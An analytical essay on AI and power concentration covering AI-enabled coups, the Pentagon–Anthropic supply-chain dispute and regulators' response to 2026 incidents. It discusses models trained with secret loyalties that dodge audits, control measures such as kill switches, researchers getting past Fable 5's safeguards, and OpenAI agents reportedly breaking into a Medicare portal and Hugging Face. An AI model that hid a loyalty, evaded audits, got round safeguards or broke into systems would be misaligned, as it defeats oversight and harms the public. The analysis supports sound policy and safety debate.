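Other critics worry that states in a long standoff would want AI that fights hard for their own side, and might train it to seek power in ways that later prove hard to control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that states would train AI to favour their own interests anyway, so the added danger is unclear. They also cannot say whether nuclear escalation is more likely under MAIM or in an open race. They prefer international agreements with inspections and penalties, but concede that there are few concrete proposals for enforcing them.

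MAIM also does little to stop a company that wants to dominate its own country. American companies cannot bomb one another, and the government protecting the company's data centres from foreign attack would itself be at risk from the company. The comparable deterrent is the state's ability to cut off the company's electricity, which works only as long as the state does not depend on the systems it would be shutting down.

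### What would settle the question

The most useful check would be to compare several companies' best unreleased models on the same tests every few months. If the gap widened as AI took over more of the research, a small lead would be growing in the way Cotra fears. If the models stayed within a few points while all of them improved at a faster rate, rivals would evidently be copying or rediscovering each other's improvements fast enough to keep up. An evaluator such as METR could make the comparison without publishing anything that helps competitors.

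A company could test for diminishing returns by holding one research team's computing power constant for several months while its AI kept improving. If discoveries kept coming faster, the improved AI would be making up for the lack of extra chips. If they slowed, computing power would be the limit, and a lead would depend on chips and power stations, which rivals can count. Government hackers could also test the company's security by trying, with its permission, to steal a model's weights. If they succeeded, a determined foreign state probably could too.

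Whether AI capability would turn into military force is harder to test in advance. One sign would be the time between an AI system designing a piece of military equipment and an army having it in large numbers. If that fell from years to weeks, the argument that slow manufacturing would limit the leader's advantage would be much weaker. To test whether AI threatens nuclear deterrence, a navy could try to track all its own missile submarines at once using AI and the best available sensors. The result would matter more than any benchmark score, but the navy would almost certainly keep it secret.

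## Who is likelier to misuse it: heads of government or heads of companies?

A lead in AI too short to disarm Russia or China might still be long enough to seize power at home, where plotters don't have to defeat the whole army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening. Whether frontier AI is safer with the state or with companies therefore depends partly on whether heads of government or heads of companies could more easily turn it against their own country.

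### The people who can refuse

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the fullest account of this danger. They start from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fire, officials to sign papers and workers to keep power stations running, and any of these people can refuse, stall or warn somebody. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely have them, because their soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same.

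A plot that needs fewer people is much easier to keep secret. Suppose, for illustration, that a plot needs 1,000 people and each has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If AI does the work of all but ten of them, the chance rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. These figures exaggerate the difference, because real people don't decide independently. A soldier who expects the plot to win is more likely to join it, so large plots stay secret more often than the formula suggests.

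An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by a few people who use AI systems to replace the people they would otherwise need to help them. Davidson and his co-authors have in mind AI that beats the best human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking, and that can run robots good enough to replace soldiers. They identify three risk factors: AI that openly obeys one person, AI that secretly does so, and a few people keeping the most capable AI to themselves.

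### AI that openly obeys one person

A president commands the armed forces, and so has a legitimate reason to want military AI to follow presidential orders. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The makers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority. When the president later gives an illegal order, some of the robots carry it out.

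A president could do a lot of damage with AI even without robots. Governments have many legal powers that they use sparingly because they are short of staff. A tax agency that can examine only a few returns has to pick the suspicious ones, but with enough AI it could examine every donor to the opposition, and each audit might be lawful. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) argues that human limitations constrained presidential power even as it expanded, and that AI removes those limitations. A president could also use AI to replace officials who might have leaked or resigned, including those at bodies meant to check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

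Much of this would happen in public, so people could easily notice it but might not be able to stop it. Legislators could refuse to fund it, judges could forbid the deployment and voters could remove the president, but they would have to act before AI had replaced the officials who carry out court orders and count votes.

The head of a company has no such authority outside the company, but automation has gone much further inside it than in any government. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August. The company's automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people read about 50 of those, at most one in a million of all the transcripts. People still set the general direction of research and decide which models to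 train and release, so a chief executive who wanted to misuse the agents would probably need a few senior colleagues to help or ignore it, but not hundreds of engineers.

Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, doubts that a ruler can escape dependence on other people this way. Autocrats have usually preferred loyal mediocrities to able subordinates, because the general who wins wars is also best placed to start a coup. A ruler who turned to AI for both loyalty and competence would still depend on engineers to build, maintain and retrain it, and couldn't judge their work. They could delay a warning by a few hours or change which threats the system flags without anyone in the palace knowing. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Kremlin tried to keep its IT specialists by deferring their conscription, subsidising their mortgages and exempting their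 firms from taxes. Most autocracies would depend on foreigners as well, because they can't build frontier AI. OpenAI and Oracle, for example, will operate the giant data centre that OpenAI is helping to build in Abu Dhabi.

This is a good reason to doubt that rulers will soon be able to do without people. It offers the public less comfort, because a ruler would need the cooperation of only a few dozen engineers, instead of an army and a civil service, and could afford to pay them very well. The need for engineers also favours heads of companies, who already employ them and can have some of them check the others. Gunitsky limits his claim to the foreseeable future, and if AI learns to maintain itself, rulers and company heads will both need fewer engineers.

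### AI that secretly obeys one person

No army would knowingly buy weapons that obeyed the head of a company, so a company head would have to hide the weapons' loyalty. Forethought describes how a chief executive might do this by replacing the research staff with AI that follows orders, then ordering it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the chief executive. Each generation passes the loyalty on to the next, until the company's models are designing or running the army's weapons. The army would test the weapons, but the models that helped prepare them for testing might already be disloyal.

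Unlike a president, the company head would risk having a secret plot discovered. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson points out that if anyone kept a copy of the model, a test invented five years later could reveal the plot. Employees might find it sooner, or somebody might go through the training records. The army would also use hundreds of specialised systems rather than one chatbot, and its contractors would review the designs. A president "is doing everything in plain sight" and claims a legitimate reason for each step.

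Daniel Filan, the interviewer, suggested another deterrent. A company that has taught an AI to deceive everyone else should worry that the AI is deceiving the company too. Davidson was not convinced, because the company would have better tests than outsiders and could train the AI to pass only the outsiders' tests. But he agreed that a chief executive who feared losing control of the AI would hesitate to spread it quickly through the army, as the plot would require.

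So far there is only weak evidence that anyone could do this. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI called this unintended, according to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*. The case shows that a model can favour its owner without anyone planning it, but the behaviour was easy to spot. Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that outside tests missed a planted loyalty unless the auditors knew whom it served, and often even then. Checks of the training data did better.

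A narrow loyalty of that kind falls far short of an AI that schemes for years on someone's behalf. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) judge in *AI Integrity* that current models lack the intelligence, independence and awareness of their own situation to do that. In a separate essay, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee predicts that plotters will wait until AI can do AI research by itself, because it could then do the technical work and pass the loyalty on. He expects the risk to become serious within a few years.

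Banerjee also thinks defenders have some advantages. The list of people a secret loyalty might serve is short enough for auditors to test a model for loyalty to each of them. It includes about 25 leaders and senior officials, or 500 to 2,000 people if it covers every insider with access to training. A plotter also has to give the AI instructions at some point, and the company can record them, though this helps much less if the plotter is the chief executive and controls the records. Banerjee also worries that governments could use secret loyalties, because he expects them to have agents inside the frontier companies by the time such loyalties become possible.

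### Who gets the best models

Companies use their new models for months before anyone else can. A chief executive could ask for a version without safety restrictions, perhaps by arguing that they slow down research, and few employees could refuse. A president who wanted the same access would have to demand it for national security or merge the companies into a state project. The early access that companies voluntarily give the US government is much more limited.

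Heads of government and heads of companies would also want the models for different things. A president who already has an army would mostly need help with politics, such as winning elections by large margins, finding gaps in the constitution and working out which opponents to prosecute. Forethought admits that nobody knows how much better AI will be than people at these tasks. A company head would first need force, and could hide hacking the army's systems more easily than building weapons factories. Hacking becomes more plausible if one company's AI designed most of those systems, because they might then share flaws.

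### The two compared

| | Head of government | Head of a company |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Commands the army and often the police | Has to subvert, hack or build it |
| Legal authority | Wide, and wider in an emergency | Covers only the company |
| Best models | Has to buy, demand or seize them | Has them months before the public |
| Expertise | Depends on suppliers' engineers | Employs the engineers |
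| People who can intervene | Judges, legislators, voters, officials who refuse | The state, directors, rivals, staff who report it |
| Need for secrecy | Low, if each step has a legal excuse | High, since discovery would probably end the attempt |

Heads of government seem more likely to misuse frontier AI successfully. They already have most of what they would need for a coup except the models, which they can buy, while the head of a company has the models but almost nothing else needed. Voters can remove a president but have no vote on who runs a company, though the state can arrest a chief executive.

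*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post from Forethought's newsletter, estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of the risk involves a head of government, while routes involving the head of a company add up to only about 8%, mainly because a company has to get past its own government. The figures combine guesses with a simple model built on more detailed guesses, so they mostly show how one well-informed person ranks the dangers.

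Even taken literally, the estimates support private control less strongly than they seem to. One of the two largest routes to misuse is a foreign autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and that danger exists whether an American company or the American government controls American models. The other is a democratic leader working with a leading AI company, which gives little reason to trust either of them. Without those two routes, the gap between presidents and company heads would be much smaller and might disappear.

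The comparison also depends on the country. Davidson thinks the risk is very large in China and Russia, whose rulers have already removed most of the checks that a democratic leader would still have to overcome. Putting AI companies under state control there would give the ruler more power, but leaving them private would do little to limit that power, because the state can already direct them.

### When they work together

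If a president and a company head cooperated, the company would provide its best models without the usual restrictions, and engineers to run them. The president would provide contracts, legal cover and an army, and could keep regulators away. Their alliance would remove the main obstacle to a corporate coup, which is the state, and one of the obstacles to a presidential coup, which is a company's refusal to help.

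A president and a chief executive who worked together to misuse AI would have good reason to distrust each other. The company could make the army's AI secretly loyal to its chief executive, and the president could have the chief executive arrested once the systems were running. This distrust makes a lasting partnership difficult, but they might need only a year or two to do the damage, and both could tell themselves that they were just doing business.

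The US government and the leading companies are sometimes close and sometimes in open conflict. At a White House lunch on 29 September, company executives and President Trump signed a commitment on AI safety, described as "morally binding". Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, notes that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties. This is not evidence of a plot, but if a company and a president did start helping each other to abuse AI, the commitment would give no outsider a right to find out. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the June order against its models suggest that companies and the government don't automatically form such alliances, though a president needs only one willing company.

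In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar describes a future in which a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and shape what people believe, while elections continue and people are content because they are getting richer. This might not look like a coup, since no soldier would have to disobey an order and it would be hard to say when anyone broke the law.

### Remedies and whom they restrain

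An army that buys AI from several companies can use their models to check one another for secret loyalties. Banerjee warns that this fails if one plotter reaches every company, or if one company gets so far ahead that no other company's models can check its models, which he thinks is more likely than not. It also fails if several weapons makers use the same company's AI to design their products. A single state project would remove the check. But having several suppliers is much less useful against a president, because three models that all openly obey the president are as dangerous as one.

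Audits for hidden loyalties can work under state or private control if the auditors are independent and see the training data, code and records as well as the finished model. In a single state project, though, the public could hardly rely on auditors who worked for the president to investigate the president. Audits are also meant to find loyalties that are secret. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that public scrutiny and market pressure may be able to deal with loyalties that a company discloses, but that secret ones need technical defences.

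The most useful protection against a president is AI that obeys the law rather than whoever gives the orders. Forethought suggests several ways to build this into weapons:

- Autonomous weapons would refuse illegal orders, and perhaps never fire on the country's own citizens.
- Commanding a large group of them would take several people's approval, possibly with a veto for a court.
- People could shut them down with a switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement.

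These measures could work whether a company or the state made the AI, though a state project would let the government write the rules meant to restrain it. The difficult part is deciding what the law requires, since a president and a court may give opposite instructions in a constitutional crisis. If the AI follows whatever a special committee says, the committee could stage the coup, and if the AI interprets the law itself, the army has handed the decision to software. Forethought recommends testing the AI on as many strange cases as possible beforehand. That would expose many mistakes, but someone would still have to choose the right answer to each case. A president with a loyal majority in the legislature could also change the law first.

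Cotra proposes making companies sell any model they use internally, which would end company heads' exclusive access while leaving the companies private. She says a third party would have to check compliance, since a company could otherwise keep its best model secret. In a state project, the nearest equivalent would be to give legislators of every major party, judges and outside auditors the same AI that the president has. Neither measure would give the people who gain access as much computing power as the company heads or the president.

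Selling every model to everyone would also give criminals and hostile states the most dangerous ones. Forethought would therefore vary access by ability. Almost anyone could have AI that is good at strategy and ordinary office work. AI that is good at hacking would go first to people who protect critical systems. Few people could use AI to design weapons, and several government bodies would oversee that work. This would keep most of the protection against a coup, because preventing one takes a number of independent people with comparable AI, far fewer than the whole public. The plan would be less reassuring to someone who thinks those people would side with one another.

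A leader determined to take power could cancel many of these measures. Forethought thinks the measures would still help, partly because many people would consider a coup only if they had an easy opportunity. A government also can't rewrite a supplier's contract by itself, although it has other ways to put pressure on the supplier.

### How much depends on future AI

Nobody has yet built an army of robot soldiers or an AI that can hide a broad loyalty for years. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) thinks seizing power by force is much harder than many people in AI safety suggest. The paper is about AI that acts for itself, so these doubts apply to human plotters only by analogy. The analogy is closer for the head of a company, who would also start without an army, than for a president, who has one.

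A president could misuse AI not much better than today's, because reading messages, matching databases and preparing prosecutions are office work, and the US government already uses AI widely for such work. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. A company head who wanted to overthrow the government would need far more capable AI. So for the next few years, heads of government are the greater danger. A company head could become as dangerous only if AI improved very quickly and one company had the best AI.

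Institutions may also defend themselves. Gunitsky describes a Chinese system called Zero Trust, which compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments found it intolerable and began to abandon it in 2019. Officials can evidently resist a system that monitors them, even in a dictatorship, though here they were resisting an anti-corruption programme. Such resistance depends on officials still being needed. Hadshar, quoted by Qureshi, doubts that checks and balances will carry over to AI, because they evolved over centuries among people working at human speed.

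Several developments would make company heads look more dangerous. One company might stay a year ahead of the rest, or become the army's only supplier. Auditors with full access might repeatedly miss loyalties that researchers had planted in AI models as a test. Companies might also let AI decide which models to train and release, so that a chief executive would no longer have to persuade any colleagues. At present outsiders would learn of this only if the companies chose to tell them, so Pistillo and colleagues want companies to use a common standard to report how much review and decision-making they have handed to AI.

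Heads of government would look more dangerous if they merged the leading AI companies, replaced election officials or inspectors with AI they controlled, or bought military AI that had to obey even their illegal orders. A realistic exercise could test whether an army's AI obeys such orders. A commander would give it a series of unlawful orders, some with a persuasive legal excuse, while judges and legislators from more than one party watched to see how many it refused.

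## Who decides on military use: the Pentagon and Anthropic

A military AI that refused every unlawful order would still carry out the lawful ones, and many uses are lawful only because no law yet covers them. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought, first in public and then in two courts, over whether a company may forbid some of those uses.

### What the military already uses

The press has reported more about military use of frontier AI than officials have confirmed. The best public record is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has had Claude Gov, a version for national-security work. By January 2026 its terms allowed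 the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

Claude's role in particular operations is less certain. In an April order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), appeals judges wrote that the Pentagon began using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations". Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, has confirmed that a contractor used it for a sensitive operation abroad, which press reports identify as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. According to Fox News, the military has also confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict with Iran and says that humans made the final decisions. The military did not name Claude, so Claude's use in that conflict is reported but not confirmed.

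It is undisputed that Anthropic gave government partners access to its Mythos model in spring 2026 and discussed collaborating on it with the White House. According to news reports that Judge Lin cites, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, used Mythos. If the reports are right, one part of the Pentagon was adopting an Anthropic model while the rest was removing the company's products as a security risk.

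### From contract to blacklist

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. It had already given the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's terms excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI identifies a target, decides that the conditions for an attack are met and launches the strike.

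That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. In his memo he also called for models "free from usage policy constraints", according to *When the Court Said Orwellian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum.

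Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the two exclusions in emails to Michael, giving a different reason for each. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given how serious a mistake could be. That objection could disappear as models improve. He objected to mass surveillance mainly because AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and better models would only strengthen this objection.

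Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. A supply chain risk designation is a finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems, and it allows the government to exclude the supplier. Hegseth was therefore threatening to treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

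Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this ban covered Amazon and Google, which hold shares in Anthropic, supply its computing power and sell to the military.

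Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Michael had written the memo justifying it. The next morning, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

The Pentagon contract was worth $100 million a year, about 0.2% of Anthropic's annualized sales as of May. The threat to its other business was far more serious. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and the company estimated that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, pressure that might have forced a smaller company to give in.

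### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. His description is weak evidence of what OpenAI agreed to, because he was criticising a competitor on the day Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer.

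Hegseth's January memo is better evidence about the industry because it required the "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. Any company that signed one afterwards presumably accepted the clause, unless the Pentagon made an exception. Such a company could still train its model to refuse some requests, but it would have little ground to object if the Pentagon asked for a version that didn't refuse. Some employees of rivals OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

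### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth had based the designation on two laws, which define a supply chain risk in similar but not identical words. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under the later law, so on 9 March Anthropic filed one case there and another in San Francisco.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
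|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | The same, or extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What it covers | National-security systems | Information technology that agencies use |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Struck down, 27 August | Upheld 2–1, 25 September |

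Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which violates the First Amendment. It had also given the company no proper chance to respond first. Michael made the official case for the designation in a four-page memo. His main fear was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. But Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government stopped defending the claim that it could. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI whose workings are opaque. The remaining reason was the government's distrust of Anthropic, which Michael had blamed partly on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

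Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to military contractors. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes. But the Pentagon's lawyer would not say whether it could lawfully cancel a contract purely to stop a company from criticising the president.

The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) viewed much the same events differently. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, and that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. A dispute over an operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

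The ruling depends heavily on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the 2018 law was aimed at hostile states and other bad actors. The majority used a dictionary sense of the word, roughly to arrange or control something with skill, which requires no bad motive. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

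Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In the law, "manipulate" comes last in a list that begins with sabotage and the malicious insertion of unwanted functions, and she read it as another act of the same kind. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, quotes her describing these as "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic had put its restrictions in a contract and argued for them openly. Henderson warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA agrees with her and had joined a brief supporting Anthropic.

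Henderson's reading seems more convincing, because the majority's definition covers almost every frontier company. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help make biological weapons. On the majority's reading, that too is controlling a product's design to deny a function, and Anthropic's main competitors all do something similar. The Secretary would still have to find that excluding a product was necessary for national security and that no milder measure was reasonably available. But the majority was easily satisfied on the second point, allowing Hegseth to make "a clean break" to avoid the delay of examining each contractor's use of Claude.

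### Where the judges disagreed about the facts

Both courts considered whether Anthropic could interfere with military systems. Judge Lin stressed that an installed model does not change. The appeals majority replied that the Pentagon can't use models "trapped in amber" and will need new versions, which Anthropic will train. Both points are right, but the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new version before the military uses it. The Pentagon would depend on any other AI company for new versions in the same way.

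They also differed over the operation abroad. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in it, which raised concern that the company might disable its software. Lin noted that Michael named no step Anthropic had taken to stop the use, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection. A commander could still reasonably worry about a supplier that asks such questions during an operation, but that worry is a better reason to find a second supplier than to call the first a saboteur.

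The majority thought Hegseth acted because Anthropic refused the contract term, not because of its opinions. The timing fits either explanation, since Amodei's refusal was also a public statement. Hegseth had tied his threat to the contract term two days earlier, which supports the majority's view. Michael's complaints about the press support Lin's view, as does the Pentagon's use of Claude for two years under similar restrictions without calling them a security risk.

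The rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested, since the appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it, but Hegseth cannot forbid those contractors to use Claude in their other business.

### The appeal

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Leon Panetta, who ran the Pentagon under President Obama, supports the request, as do other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians (Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

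Morse (2026) predicts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small sample. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November, with no settlement. The August ruling may not last either, since Axios's *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

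### The case for elected officials

The Pentagon's supporters argue that an elected president, not an unelected supplier, answers for how the country fights. The appeals majority wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). It also took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing an operation to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

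People who like Anthropic's two exclusions can test this argument by imagining an exclusion they would dislike. For example, a frontier company with large sales in China could forbid the use of its models to defend Taiwan, even though Congress has approved the defence and the army's planning software runs on the company's model. If the company announced the ban during the war, soldiers might die because of a business decision. Most people would want the government to be able to overrule the company.

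If the company had put the ban in its first contract, though, the army could have bought from another company. The argument for government authority is therefore much stronger against surprise restrictions than against terms the government knew about when it signed. Anthropic's two exclusions were in its terms from the beginning.

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief for the government in the Washington case. Its lawyer, Joel Thayer, says a company may decline the government's business but can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". This is fair, because contractors build their own products on a model and can't quickly replace it. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. Michael also says that in December Anthropic offered to consider exceptions to its exclusions if officials phoned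 for permission when the need arose. That made the terms more flexible, but a commander under attack could hardly wait for a company's permission.

### The case for the supplier

Anthropic claimed the right to refuse some uses of its product, even lawful ones, but did not claim to set military policy. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

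Surveillance is a good test of that claim. American agencies have bought people's phone location records from commercial brokers without a warrant. A hundred analysts who each studied 50 people a day would need about 180 years to get through 330 million Americans, so Congress had little reason to forbid it. With enough chips, copies of a frontier model could do it in days and flag everyone who had attended a protest. If each step is legal, "any lawful use" permits all of it. Congress has never considered whether to allow surveillance on this scale, so a company that refuses to help is not overruling it.

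The example also shows how little a refusal can achieve, since the agency can go to another company and the next head of Anthropic could drop the exclusion. Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude to do, so it might never learn that someone had broken its terms. It has no technical means of enforcing those terms on Claude Gov, but if it discovered a breach, it could sue or stop supplying new versions.

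A government that can't persuade a supplier might try to compel it. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, argues that compelling Anthropic would violate its right to free speech. Anthropic would have had to create new models that would do the two things it objects to, and in *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023) the Supreme Court ruled that Colorado could not force a designer to make wedding websites she objected to. The argument is stronger for restrictions that Anthropic trains into a model than for limits that exist only in a contract, which the Pentagon could ignore without Anthropic creating anything.

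The two sides' principles are compatible for most purposes. Elected officials can decide how the country fights, and a company can decide what it sells, as long as the officials can buy from another supplier. The principles conflict when the government uses its power over other businesses to punish a company for refusing, as Hegseth did in his order to contractors.

### What the dispute shows about control

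The Pentagon got AI on the terms it wanted despite Anthropic's refusal, but the refusal made those terms public. Judges, journalists and survey respondents could debate autonomous weapons and mass surveillance because a private company had turned down a contract and then sued. In a state-run project, the same disagreement would probably have stayed secret.

The case gives less reason to think that private ownership makes a company independent. The government owned no part of Anthropic, yet within four days it threatened to compel the company's services, banned it from every agency and told its business partners to stop working with it. Within a month, the San Francisco court suspended the measures challenged there. In Washington, the appeals judges refused to suspend the other designation while they considered it, and weighed the military's needs against a "relatively contained risk of financial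 harm to a single private company". Anthropic had the money to keep fighting and a product that officials still wanted. Other companies may conclude that agreeing is cheaper than fighting, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether they had agreed willingly.

### What Congress could settle

Congress could remove most of the original disagreement by passing laws on the two uses. It could require a person to approve each use of lethal force, as about four in five Americans want, with exceptions for defences such as missile interceptors. It could also require a warrant before an agency uses AI to build profiles of Americans from data it has bought. Both limits would then apply under a contract for "any lawful use", and they would bind every supplier. For years the main American rule on autonomous weapons has been a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite on its own.

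Congress could instead explicitly allow these uses. Anthropic could still decline to sell, but it could no longer say that lawmakers had overlooked the question.

The dispute over the supply chain label needs a smaller change. Congress could limit the 2018 law to hidden or hostile interference and state that openly agreed contract terms don't count. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the law's legislative history already points to different threats from the one the Pentagon described. The same amendment could address the Pentagon's reasonable worry by requiring suppliers to disclose every restriction before they sign and forbidding them to add more or withdraw a model during an operation.

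Enforcement would be harder because most of the evidence would be classified. Someone outside the chain of command would need to read the military's instructions to its AI, and Congress would have to give that person a security clearance, technical staff and protection from dismissal by the Secretary of War.

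## Can regulators act in time?

A law on military AI helps only if officials learn of violations in time. The record for 2026 is mixed, though many people who fear the weaponisation of frontier AI assume that officials will always be too late. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models about a day after officials heard of a problem with one of them, but the Australian government heard about a break-in at one of its own websites 83 days after it happened.

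| Event in 2026 | When it happened | When authorities learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos can find and exploit unknown software flaws | Released in April | By April, from Anthropic | Advised on who should get it |
| Researchers get past some of Fable 5's safeguards | Soon after 9 June | 11 June, from Amazon | Export-control order on 12 June |
| OpenAI agent breaks into an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | 10 September, from OpenAI | Began checks on 11 September, told the public on 23 September |
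| OpenAI agent breaks into Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers | July | July, before OpenAI noticed | Australian advice on 24 July, European questions in October |

Nobody in these cases was trying to seize power. People plotting to do so would work much harder to avoid notice, so the delays would probably be longer.

### Mythos in April

Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model before any government told it to. The model could find flaws in software that experts had examined for decades and combine them into a working attack. Anthropic therefore gave it only to 12 American technology and financial firms at first, so that they could repair their own systems before attackers had a similar model. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic then added about 40 American software companies in consultation with US security agencies. The company later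 proposed 111 more organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved the list.

The arrangement began to break down when Anthropic told officials that it had added about 50 more organisations. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic says it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. According to a *Washington Post* report that Herrera and Nolan cite, the National Security Agency was urging emergency export controls before Anthropic released Fable 5.

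By early June, officials had known about this capability for around two months and had approved most of the organisations using it. But they had no binding rule on what a company must do before giving more people access to such a model.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted partners. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who says the company had told the government about the launch several times and the government did not object.

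Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to do some security work that its safeguards were meant to block. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning.

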